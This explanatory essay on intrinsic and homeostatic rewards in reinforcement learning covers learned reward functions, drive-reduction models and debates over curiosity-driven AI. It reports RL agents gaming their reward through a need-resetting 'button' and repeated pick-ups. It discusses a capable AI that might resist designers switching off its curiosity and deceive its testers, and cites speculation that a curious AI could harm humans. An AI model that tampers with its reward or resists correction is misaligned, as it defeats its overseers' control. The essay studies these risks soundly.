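Muslimani and colleagues provide some evidence that rewards are hard to judge by eye. They used a related world, called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent has to find food and water and can't eat while it is thirsty. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning compared reward functions in pairs. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that led to better behaviour 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function matched an expert's ranking of example behaviours, they were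 right 93% of the time. The study was small, but most practical problems are harder to picture than a world with 16 squares and two needs.

### Learning the intrinsic reward

Testing every candidate is impractical when a reward function has thousands of parameters. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with a neural network that learns an intrinsic reward while the agent learns its policy. Each round has two steps:

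1. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the sum of external and intrinsic reward.
2. The method calculates how a slightly different intrinsic reward would have changed that adjustment, and adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase external return alone.

Agents with a learned intrinsic reward beat the baseline in all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison favoured the new method somewhat, because Zheng, Oh and Singh tuned its settings for each game and left the baseline at its defaults. When simulated robots received external reward only every 20 steps, the learned reward helped in four of five cases and hurt in the other.

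They then trained the robots' policies on the learned intrinsic reward alone. Three of the five robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse, and the simulated cheetah did better. These policies never received external reward directly, but the network that produced their intrinsic reward had learned from external reward.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes a later method that learns one reward function over many lives. Every agent starts with a random policy, and only the reward function carries over from one life to the next. The reward can depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, and training adjusts the function to increase external return over the whole life.

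In one world, the agent had 200 episodes to find and exploit a hidden goal, which stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there. Ordinary curiosity bonuses kept drawing it away from the goal. In another world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to discourage the agent from its favourite object a few episodes before each swap, which helped the agent adapt faster.

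The period over which the designer measured success also mattered. In a third world, one object was worth anything from −1 to 1, and the agent could find out its value only by collecting it. A reward function trained to maximise external return in each episode discouraged the agent from testing the object, because a bad result made that episode worse. One trained to maximise return over the agent's whole life encouraged testing, because what the agent learned in a single bad episode could improve all the later ones.

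The learned reward still helped new agents when the experimenters reversed the effects of the agents' movements or used a different learning algorithm. An agent that carried over its policy learned faster under the original conditions but did poorly after the reversal. All these worlds were small grids, so it is unclear how well the result extends to larger problems. According to *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), most methods for designing intrinsic rewards still rely on heuristics.

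*How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019) studies the setting closest to the 10,000 steps with empty boxes. Its agents alternate between practice, where they get no external reward, and matches, where they do. The method uses match results to adjust the practice reward, so the agents learn what is worth practising.

In all this work, an external standard, such as worms, game points or match results, selects the intrinsic reward. The agent that played with empty boxes got no food for half its life, but opening them was rewarding only because a search had chosen its reward function by counting the meals of thousands of other agents. External reward can therefore determine an agent's intrinsic reward even while the agent receives none. How good the intrinsic reward is then depends on the worlds used to select it. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) found that a reward selected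 this way helped agents on a new task but failed when they had access to a shortcut that had been absent from the search.

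## Rewards for relieving a need, and how agents cheat them

The hungry agent in the hall lost 1 point for every step it spent hungry. A designer could instead reward it for becoming less hungry. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) develops this into a mathematical version of Hull's idea that food is rewarding because it reduces a drive. An agent can't relieve more hunger than it has, so its total reward is limited. Some researchers think this limit would make AI systems with needs safer than systems that maximise a score, but in recent experiments it didn't stop agents from cheating.

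### How much a meal is worth

Homeostatic reinforcement learning describes a body by a list of internal levels, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as blood sugar and temperature. Each level has a set point h*, the value at which the body works best. The drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

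Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes large deviations count for disproportionately more. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single need, the drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose the set point for energy is 5 and a meal adds 1:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same meal gives a very hungry agent seven times the reward it gives a slightly hungry one, and it gives a full agent a negative reward.

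Other needs also affect the reward for a meal. An agent that is 2 short of energy and not thirsty gets a reward of 3. If it is also 3 short of water, the same meal lowers its drive only from 9.85 to 9.06, for a reward of 0.79. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way hunger suppresses an animal's interest in sex.

The formula also gives a sure meal a higher reward than a gamble with the same average size. With energy at 1, a sure meal of 1 unit gives a reward of 7, while an even chance of nothing or 2 units gives 6 on average. But under the energy-budget rule, a bird that would otherwise starve overnight should gamble. The formula doesn't account for this because its drive rises smoothly and doesn't include the overnight deadline.

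An agent can learn to act before a need arises, which Hull's theory had trouble explaining. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, showing that they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early reduced its total later deviation from normal temperature.

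### Why the agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted relief also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, with earlier deviations counting for more. Write D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. If the agent ends at its set point, collecting the terms gives

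return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the sum in the second brackets, its total discounted drive.

Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and that sum disappears. The return is then just the starting drive minus the final drive, however the agent got there. Here are three ways of ending a drive of 9:

| Drive over time | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.9 |
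|---|---|---|
| 9, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, 4, 1, 0 | 9 | 8.51 |
| 9, 25, 4, 0 | 9 | 6.14 |

The last agent nearly triples its drive before relieving it. Without discounting, this doesn't lower its total reward, because the reward for relieving the extra drive cancels the penalty for building it up. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. But the argument depends on rewarding the agent for changes in its drive. An agent that lost points in proportion to its drive at every step, as the agent in the hall did, would prefer the direct route even without discounting.

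With discounting, the two kinds of reward lead to the same choices if the designer scales them properly. In the hall, where finding food takes three steps, the designer has to keep the penalty for effort and set the reward for relief to 9. The agent is then willing to search at the same odds of finding food as before, because the discounted reward, 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, equals the discounted hunger penalty that a successful search used to avoid. Searching and staying hungry each have the same value as they did after the designer added 1 to every reward, so the hungry agent has no reason to end its life.

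But a full agent might have a reason to end its life. Its drive is already zero, so it can't earn a positive return, and it will be penalised when it gets hungry again. If ending its life has a value of 0, the best time to do it is right after a meal. A designer can prevent this by treating death as a very large deviation from the set point.

### When taste replaces food

An animal tastes food well before the food changes its blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain calculates reward from the relief it expects, based on taste and smell. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not when a tube delivered the same amount to the stomach. Saccharin is rewarding even though it relieves no hunger, because it tastes like food.

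Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward for each meal. If a meal adds 1 unit of energy and the drive is the squared deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2. With T = 4, the agent keeps eating until it is 2 units over its real set point. Better learning wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent gets more reward by overeating.

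### Several needs in one agent

Needs can make an agent move around to fetch what it lacks. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of keeping their internal levels stable. It is less clear whether needs also make an agent explore. Keramati and Gutkin's theory does not cover rewards for novelty, and Yoshida and colleagues recommend adding a curiosity reward when a homeostatic agent needs to explore more.

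Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, found that the way an agent combines its needs can reduce how much random exploration it requires. They placed four resources around the corners of a grid. At each step, the agent moved one square and absorbed whatever resources were there, while all four of its internal levels dropped slightly. The resources never ran out. The agent saw only the squares around it and its own levels, which began at 0.5 and had set points of 5. It had one life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

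One version had a single neural network, which learned from the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one need, with about the same total number of parameters as the single network. At each step, this agent added the four networks' estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total.

Both agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long this took, from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer random period. The agent with four learners didn't need a long one, since after just one step it kept its levels at least as close to their set points as the best single learners did. If anything, the comparison favoured the single learner, because Dulberg and colleagues had chosen the discount factor that suited it best.

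They suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it meet the others. Suppose the food network values going left at 3 and right at 1, while the water network values left at 0 and right at 4. The totals are 3 for left and 5 for right, so the agent goes right, and the food network learns about squares that the agent would never have visited by following that network alone. As the agent drinks, its thirst falls and another need begins to determine where it goes.

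This explanation is plausible, but the 2022 experiment measured how well the agents met their needs, not how much of the grid they explored. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer study by the same group, supports the explanation with further analysis and finds that separate learners also cope better as the number of needs grows. But an agent that knows where to find all four resources could still walk the same circuit forever.

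Dulberg and colleagues also fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The single learner then had trouble keeping the other three stable, while the agent with four learners was hardly affected. They treat this as a test of how well each agent copes with a situation it has never seen. But fixing the level also changed the single learner's reward, because the fixed need was 15 away from its set point, which made the combined drive at least 225. Relieving another need from a deviation of 2 to a deviation of 1 then gave a reward of only about 0.03, compared with 3 if it were the only need. The separate learners still got 3. Some of the four-learner agent's advantage therefore came from the way the formula combines needs.

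### A button that relieves every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether the limit on total relief keeps agents from wireheading, or getting reward by tampering with the signal or its inputs. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, with more for getting there sooner.

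Metoyer's agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open or close a door. Each need started at 0.5, grew slowly and had a set point of 0. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Relieving the needs was a reasonable hint about the task, since an agent that explores, takes the key and opens the door has done most of the task.

Metoyer then gave the agents a button, an extra action that set all three needs to zero. The first press gives a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, the drive ten steps later is only 3 × (10/160)² ≈ 0.012, so a second press gives a reward of only 0.012. The agent also loses that amount in penalties while its needs grow. Whatever it does, its net relief can't exceed the 0.75 it started with.

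An agent that presses the button and never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. A typical shortest route takes 17 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal that quickly adds about 0.83. The agent does best by pressing the button once or twice and then solving the task. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts and found that, at the growth rates used with the button, the best solution found always had a return of at least 1.46, about twice the most an agent could earn without solving the task.

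The trained agents did much worse. Metoyer trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy a little after each batch of experience. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Without the button, 71 of 80 runs solved DoorKey, but with it only 2 of 80 did. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key, open a locked door and pick up a ball, the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. Metoyer had expected 6 of those 20 runs to succeed.

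The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't tamper with them. In one DoorKey setting, the agent succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone and in all 20 with the needs added. When it also had a button that relieved the needs without effort, it succeeded in 1 of 20, which was worse than having no need-based reward.

### An agent that never learned the task

An agent can behave badly because of its reward or because of its learner. The reward is at fault if the best policy under it is a bad one, as with the bonus for tasty food. A better learner would only follow that policy more reliably. If the best policy is good but training doesn't find it, the problem is the learner. Metoyer's DoorKey result is a failure of this second kind, because the best policy still solved the task.

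These agents behaved close to randomly rather than pressing the button obsessively. They pressed it on between 6% and 27% of their steps, depending on the setting, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Yet they collected 93–96% of the greatest possible relief.

Metoyer suggests this happens because that relief is so easy to get. An agent acting at random presses the button about once every seven steps, so its needs never grow much. It already gets almost all the relief it could, so it has little to gain by changing its behavior. The goal gives a much larger reward, but an untrained agent reaches it only occasionally, and the frequent small rewards may obscure the rare large one when PPO rescales each batch of experience.

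The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first, and the other 70 had never learned it. But Metoyer didn't test the explanation directly or vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents that end up acting almost at random.

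### Paying to press

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press in the DoorKey setting where needs grew by 1/160 per step:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

According to a calculation for a smaller grid, a perfect agent would stop pressing the button at a penalty of about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.1, PPO solved all 20 runs, though more slowly than without the button. Metoyer had expected it to keep pressing and to solve only 3.

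The success at 0.1 makes sense for an agent that starts out acting at random. Pressing on one step in seven then brings a total discounted penalty of about 1.4 over a whole episode, more than all the relief the agent could get. At 0.01, the total is only about 0.14, so acting at random still yields a net gain.

A designer can only penalize tampering that they know about and can detect. In that case, it might be simpler to remove the button. The penalty is also an external reward, so it brings back the outside supervision that an agent driven by its own needs was supposed to do without.

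### Growing needs and exploration

The needs seem to have made agents learn DoorKey faster through one-off rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, not through growing hunger. Metoyer chose to reward these actions because they lead to the goal. To test whether growing hunger mattered, Metoyer compared agents whose needs grew with agents whose needs never returned after relief. Agents with growing needs typically first solved the task after about 312,000 training steps, and the others after about 283,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

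Metoyer also removed those two needs, leaving only the need for new views, and compared it with an ordinary novelty bonus based on visit counts. The agent succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with the bonus. With the need for new views, it succeeded in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times faster. The need starts at 0.5 and each new view reduces it by 0.1, so about five new views use up almost all of the reward until the need grows back, a limit the novelty bonus doesn't have. But this can't be the whole explanation, because faster growth gives the agent more to relieve and still made the results worse.

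Growing needs also made another kind of cheating more common, one that doesn't require a button or any other way to change the needs directly. In DoorKey, an agent can relieve the need to pick something up by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. No agent settled into this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. It was a poor strategy even by the agent's own reward, because its other two needs kept growing. At still faster growth, the agents' total relief was well below zero. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

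### Needs chosen by a search

Metoyer chose these needs by hand, so perhaps a better set would keep agents from exploiting the button. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer used a search to choose the needs, much as Singh and colleagues had searched for the best reward. Each candidate had four needs, relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The search set how much each need mattered, how far one event relieved it, and how fast it grew back.

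An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates. Metoyer judged the candidates by how well agents learned DoorKey and UnlockPickup, two tasks with a key and a door, and then tested the winner of each search on a new task, a harder version of KeyCorridor. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, so learning quickly and learning well both raise the score.

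| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | Harder KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Metoyer's original needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The evolutionary winner clearly helped on the new task, although only 4 of its 20 runs reached the 90% standard. All 20 runs with the original needs reached it, but in KeyCorridor Metoyer had tied those needs to the key and the locked door, so they contained more information about the task. The evolutionary winner rewarded only the first door or box that the agent opened or closed. Metoyer guesses that, because KeyCorridor has several doors, the agent may have used up this reward before it got to the one that mattered.

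Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the evolutionary winner and a button that set all four needs to zero. The button lowered the average success rate from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task from all 20 to 4. Agents with the button did worse than those trained on the task reward alone.

The first press was worth 0.64, the most relief an agent could get in total. After the press, only the need for new views grows back. Over a 17-step walk, that regrowth would lower the return by about 0.002, while reaching the goal would add about 0.83. Here too, the agent would have done best to press the button and then solve the task, so this looks like another failure of the learner.

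The search could have chosen needs that penalized the first press, because it could give any need a negative weight. But no candidate had encountered the button, so candidates that would have resisted it scored no better than the rest. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the worlds where a search selects rewards, which would help against exploits the designer can think of.

### Whether bounded goals are safer

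*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that AI systems should have goals that are satisfied by the right amount of something, as hunger is. An agent rewarded for every unit of food always has a reason to get more, whereas a homeostatic agent loses reward if it has too much or too little, so it has less to gain from extreme actions. Giving it several needs should also keep it from pursuing one at the expense of the rest, since no amount of food makes up for a lack of water.

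Pihlakas turned these ideas into small grid worlds for testing agents. In one, the agent has to keep its food and water within limits while collecting gold, which has no limit. Pihlakas writes that agents shouldn't be able to exploit the scoring, because it combines several goals and rewards each additional unit of the same thing less than the last.

Metoyer's results support part of this case. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up, with no limit on the total, agents in all 20 runs kept picking things up, about 297 times per episode. This earned them around 77 points per episode, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1, so ignoring the goal was the best policy under that reward. A limit of 0.75 on the total removes that incentive, which matters more as learners get better at finding the best policy.

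But the limit didn't make the agents learn that policy. Metoyer's reward covered several needs and gave less for relieving a need that was already small, yet agents still exploited it by using the button and by repeatedly picking up the key. Pihlakas's scoring may be harder to exploit in worlds without such a button, but having several bounded goals clearly doesn't prevent exploitation in general.

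A limit on reward also doesn't limit how much effort an agent will make to secure it. An agent with a full pantry could keep adding locks, because each one slightly lowers the chance that it will go hungry. It will eventually have to stop guarding the pantry to meet its other needs, unless it can get another machine to do the guarding.

*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* points to another possible advantage of homeostatic control. People's priorities change as their needs change, which suggests that an intelligent agent's goals can stay flexible. A developer might therefore be able to redirect such an agent by adjusting its needs. However, the agent might also be able to adjust them itself, and Metoyer's button is a simple example of what could happen then.

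All of Metoyer's evidence comes from small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, so other learners might ignore the button or exploit it more effectively. The agents also always had a task reward, and solving the task remained the best policy only because of that reward. If relief had been their only reward, they could have earned the full 0.75 by pressing the button on the first step and kept it by pressing on every later step. No policy could earn more, so even an agent that learned perfectly would gain nothing by leaving the button.

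## The case for and against agents with only intrinsic motivation

Metoyer's agents had a reason to leave the button only because they also earned a reward for the task. Some researchers would still leave out task rewards, mostly because they doubt anyone could write enough of them for an agent that has to cope with the whole world. Others think a capable agent doesn't need curiosity, or that a purely curious one would be dangerous.

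### Where nobody keeps score

In Breakout, points arrive every few seconds. A baby in a cot gets nothing of the kind, and the most common argument for intrinsic reward starts from that difference:

1. Outside games and tests, an agent rarely receives a score.
2. A reinforcement learning agent needs some reward to learn from.
3. So an agent that can learn anywhere has to produce its own reward.

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) applies this to people. Natural selection favours those who leave descendants, but reproduction comes roughly 100 billion steps of neural activity after birth, too far ahead for a brain to plan for. A growing brain therefore needs a nearer goal that helps with almost any later one. Cannell proposes empowerment, because health, knowledge, money and allies all let people do more later, whatever they turn out to want.

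Simulations give this some support. Agents rewarded only with approximations of empowerment have used keys, blocked lava, escaped predators and learned to walk and jump. But these worlds were simple, and the agents often knew from the start what their actions would do. An agent without that knowledge can't tell where it has control, which is why empowerment did badly in Gruaz and colleagues' mazes. Cannell therefore expects an intelligent agent to look for surprises first and for control later.

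Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, doubts that people work this way. He argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) that a baby can't calculate what will give it more options in twenty years. He thinks evolution has instead provided many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, that usually protect a person's options, and that people learn other useful tastes, such as liking money, from experience. Cannell replies that a baby learns to control its arms and to influence its parents through one general mechanism. But he accepts Byrnes's guess that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code. If so, people are poor evidence that one or two intrinsic rewards are enough.

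Another problem is that the argument is a good reason to add intrinsic reward where external reward is rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but not to take the external reward away.

### The dishwashing robot

A stronger argument for removing external reward is that engineers are bad at designing it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a robot to wash dishes and rewards it for each clean one. The engineer then adds a penalty for breakages, a higher reward for delicate glasses, and terms for saving energy and keeping quiet. Each term needs a weight, and the weights are arbitrary. If the robot later moves to a student canteen with no delicate glasses, the engineer may want different weights, but by then it may be too late to change them.

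The weights can also have consequences the engineer never intended. Suppose the robot gains 3 points for a clean glass and loses 20 for a broken one. Washing a glass then has a positive expected reward as long as the chance of breaking it is below 3/23, or about 13%. These weights make breaking one glass in eight acceptable, which the engineer probably didn't notice.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* also objects to having to design and adjust such functions case by case, and proposes empowerment as a more universal one. The conclusion in both cases is that an agent's basic reward shouldn't mention any particular task.

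Rewards are hard to specify, and broader goals make this harder. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes imagines a 700-page book on how an AI should behave ethically, and writes that nobody knows how to turn such a book into code that computes a reward. But a universal reward doesn't solve the engineer's problem. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare two simulated robot ants. The one rewarded for speed to the right ends up only running to the right, while the one that follows the maximum occupancy principle walks, jumps, turns and spins. If an engineer removed a dishwasher's reward for clean dishes, that reward could no longer be specified wrongly, but the dishwasher would also no longer be told to clean them. If it were as versatile as the second ant, it would find many things to do with a plate, few of which would end with a clean plate in the rack.

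An engineer could also keep the external reward and make it easier to correct. David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested something like this in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn from measured consequences, such as a user's exam results or heart rate, instead of from a human judge's opinion of each action before its effects are known. The user's feedback would help determine which measurements count. The robot's reward could then change when it moved to the canteen, but someone would still have to notice that the reward was wrong.

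### Animals that explore on a full stomach

Moreno-Bote and colleagues' main argument is that an animal's lasting objective is to explore and act in varied ways, and that eating serves this objective. One premise is that animals keep exploring after they have met their needs. For example, newborn babies move their limbs for no apparent purpose, and children choose harder games when they play for fun than when they play to win. The other premise is that an agent maximising a fixed external reward would behave in less and less varied ways as it learned, until it settled on one best action in each state.

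Switching between several external rewards could make an agent's behavior more varied. But the agent would need a rule for choosing which reward to pursue, another rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, a little man in the head who would need another little man in his own. They solve it by putting one permanent intrinsic objective at the top.

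The premise about external reward is weaker than it looks, because having one best action in each state still allows very varied behavior if the state includes the agent's hunger, the weather and everything it currently believes. A Bayes-optimal agent follows a fixed rule of this sort and still explores. A full animal that will be hungry tomorrow may also have a good reason to look for food today. Any single total at the top would end the regress, including Keramati and Gutkin's drive, which combines several needs in one number.

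Moreno-Bote and colleagues also think an intrinsic objective handles danger more sensibly than an infinite penalty for death. They think the penalty would drive an agent as far from danger as it could get, while an agent that values variety would use all the space that is safe. But the penalty seems to push the agent that far only if its actions can go wrong. If they always work as intended, the agent avoids the penalty just as completely one step from a cliff as a mile away.

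Evidence from the brain doesn't settle the matter either. Mice exploring an arena without any reward release dopamine in spontaneous bursts. When a burst coincides with a movement, the mouse becomes more likely to repeat that movement, and its later movement sequences become more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the dopamine may signal how surprising the next action is, which would fit their theory. But dopamine could reward surprising actions even if taking them isn't the animal's highest objective.

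If animals are driven only by an intrinsic objective, natural selection has kept that objective in line with survival, because only animals that managed to eat and breed passed it on. A designer who copied it into a machine would need something else to keep it in line with what people want.

### When reward is enough

The opposite view is that "reward is enough", the title of a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues. The essayist Gwern defends this view in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, arguing that training strengthens whatever helps an agent earn reward. If curiosity helps, it will develop without anyone building it in, and if it doesn't, the agent is better off without it.

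On this account, curiosity develops only if the environment contains surprises that no ready-made behaviour could handle, but not so many that what the agent learns is useless a moment later. The agent also has to be able to remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of finding it. That would explain why the young are more curious than the old and why plants aren't curious at all.

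Machines may escape some of these conditions. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because an adult cat's brain can't be copied into it. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new body. Robots could also pool their experience, so no single robot would have to be curious. Gwern describes a fleet in which each robot acts with complete conviction on one theory of how the world works, and the shared model learns from their successes and failures. If food lay in one of eight rooms, eight robots could each search a different room, certain the food was there, and after one trip the whole fleet would know where it was.

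Gwern points out that AI systems can learn from enormous amounts of human data, including footage of people performing idiotic stunts, and so might need little exploration of their own. They would still depend on human curiosity, because it produced much of that data. Learning from human data works less well for questions that no human has looked into.

Reward also can't strengthen curiosity until curiosity has led to reward at least once. That can take far too long where rewards are rare, which is why Liu and colleagues gave their language model agent a bonus for novelty. Reward alone may well be enough for an agent with unlimited practice, but designers add curiosity for agents with limited practice.

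### Looking for information without being curious

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In an online supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they consider whether such an AI would come to share the human love of discovery. Those who think it would usually argue that a mind has to investigate the world to act well in it, and that curiosity is what makes minds investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first claim, but they argue that a mind can do without curiosity by estimating the value of information and investigating whenever that value is high enough.

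Some discoveries are hard to value in advance. A person who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure, though no obvious calculation would have shown that digging was worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's sense of which oddities deserve attention comes from past cases where looking proved useful. A different kind of mind could study the same cases and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange noises but digging up odd soil only when digging takes little effort. It could then revise the policy as results came in.

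They illustrate the difference with an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would use all the other galaxies to make the best recipe and eat only that until the end of time. This AI would explore cheesecake more thoroughly than any human has, without liking novelty.

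Such an AI wouldn't give itself a curiosity drive either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding one to a chess player trying to become fond of pawns. Good players protect their pawns when it helps them win, and fondness would only get in the way.

The weak point is that the full value of information is intractable to calculate, and even a rough policy for investigating oddities has to come from experience. A superintelligence might have plenty of experience, but a new agent has none, and it can't infer that information is useful when it doesn't yet know that anything is. Singh and colleagues' bird, for example, was a limited learner with no reward for novelty, and it kept returning to an empty corridor.

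Byrnes's position lies between the two. In *The technical alignment problem*, he writes that an AI may need a curiosity drive to become generally capable. Once it is intelligent enough, its designers could probably turn the drive off without making it less capable, and doing so should eventually make it more capable. The agent would then read a dull book if it needed the information, and wouldn't spend hours on a fascinating puzzle that led nowhere. Barto and Şimşek similarly suggest limiting intrinsic reward to an early phase of development.

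This seems the most plausible account of the need for curiosity, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of it. They allow that an AI might start with a curiosity drive and later replace it with something more efficient, and that training might leave some useful habits among an AI's final goals, as evolution did with people.

That last possibility makes the timing important. The agent stops learning if designers turn its curiosity off too early, but if they wait too long, it may be capable, value its curiosity, and have a reason to stop them. Byrnes expects that designers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, and has no good answer for how to run such trials safely on systems that might deceive their testers.

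### The robot that gets bored with its charger

Even a robot of modest ability can run into trouble if curiosity is its only motivation. Korein (2010), in *Interactions Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, describes a robot that recharges its battery because charging is novel. Once it understands exactly how charging works, it gets "bored", leaves the charger and runs out of power. Another robot falls off a table, finds the experience very novel, and looks for more tables to fall off.

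Korein tested a version of this with a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, which had toys, fire and a place to recharge. The robot's battery started at 100 and lost 1 at every step. It earned intrinsic reward when it predicted the result of an action better than it ever had before in the same state. Some versions of the robot also earned external reward for recharging when the battery wasn't nearly full, and lost reward for touching fire or bumping into things. Each version had five runs of 40,000 steps.

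Robots with only intrinsic reward regularly let their batteries fall far below zero. Robots with the external reward rarely did so after the first 10,000 steps, even when the intrinsic reward counted for five times as much. They also typically suffered less than two-thirds as much damage. Robots that moved at random ended up predicting their world better than any of the others, including the curious ones. Korein attributes this to a flaw in the system or the environment, possibly that motivated robots repeated a few actions and their networks became too specialised.

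The experiment makes boredom look more dangerous than it has to be. The robot could still move and learn with a flat battery, so it lost nothing by running flat. The discount factor was also only 0.3, so a reward three steps away counted for less than 3% of its value, and the robot could hardly have planned to recharge now in order to explore later.

A curious agent that plans far enough ahead should keep its battery charged without any special reward for doing so, because staying alive helps with almost any goal. Moreno-Bote and colleagues' theory predicts this, since an animal or robot that has run out of energy can no longer do anything varied.

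But this defence covers only what the agent needs. A curious robot in a kitchen has a reason to protect its battery, but no reason to protect the crockery unless it finds whole plates more interesting than broken ones.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

In July 2023 Elon Musk proposed building a very powerful AI on roughly that exception. Musk had just founded an AI company, xAI, and wanted its AI to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". Scott Alexander quotes the proposal at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The argument goes like this:

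1. Any morality that programmers put into an AI will be somebody's in particular, and the AI might flip to its opposite.
2. An AI that wants to understand the universe will prefer what is interesting.
3. Humanity is "much more interesting than not", as the Earth is more interesting than Mars.
4. So a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side.

Alexander shares Musk's dislike of fixing one group's values in an AI forever, but thinks that Musk's plan for a curious AI wouldn't work and would be a disaster if it did. An AI could find people interesting without wanting them to flourish, just as many scientists are curious about fruit flies but rarely help them. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or decide that it could learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest.

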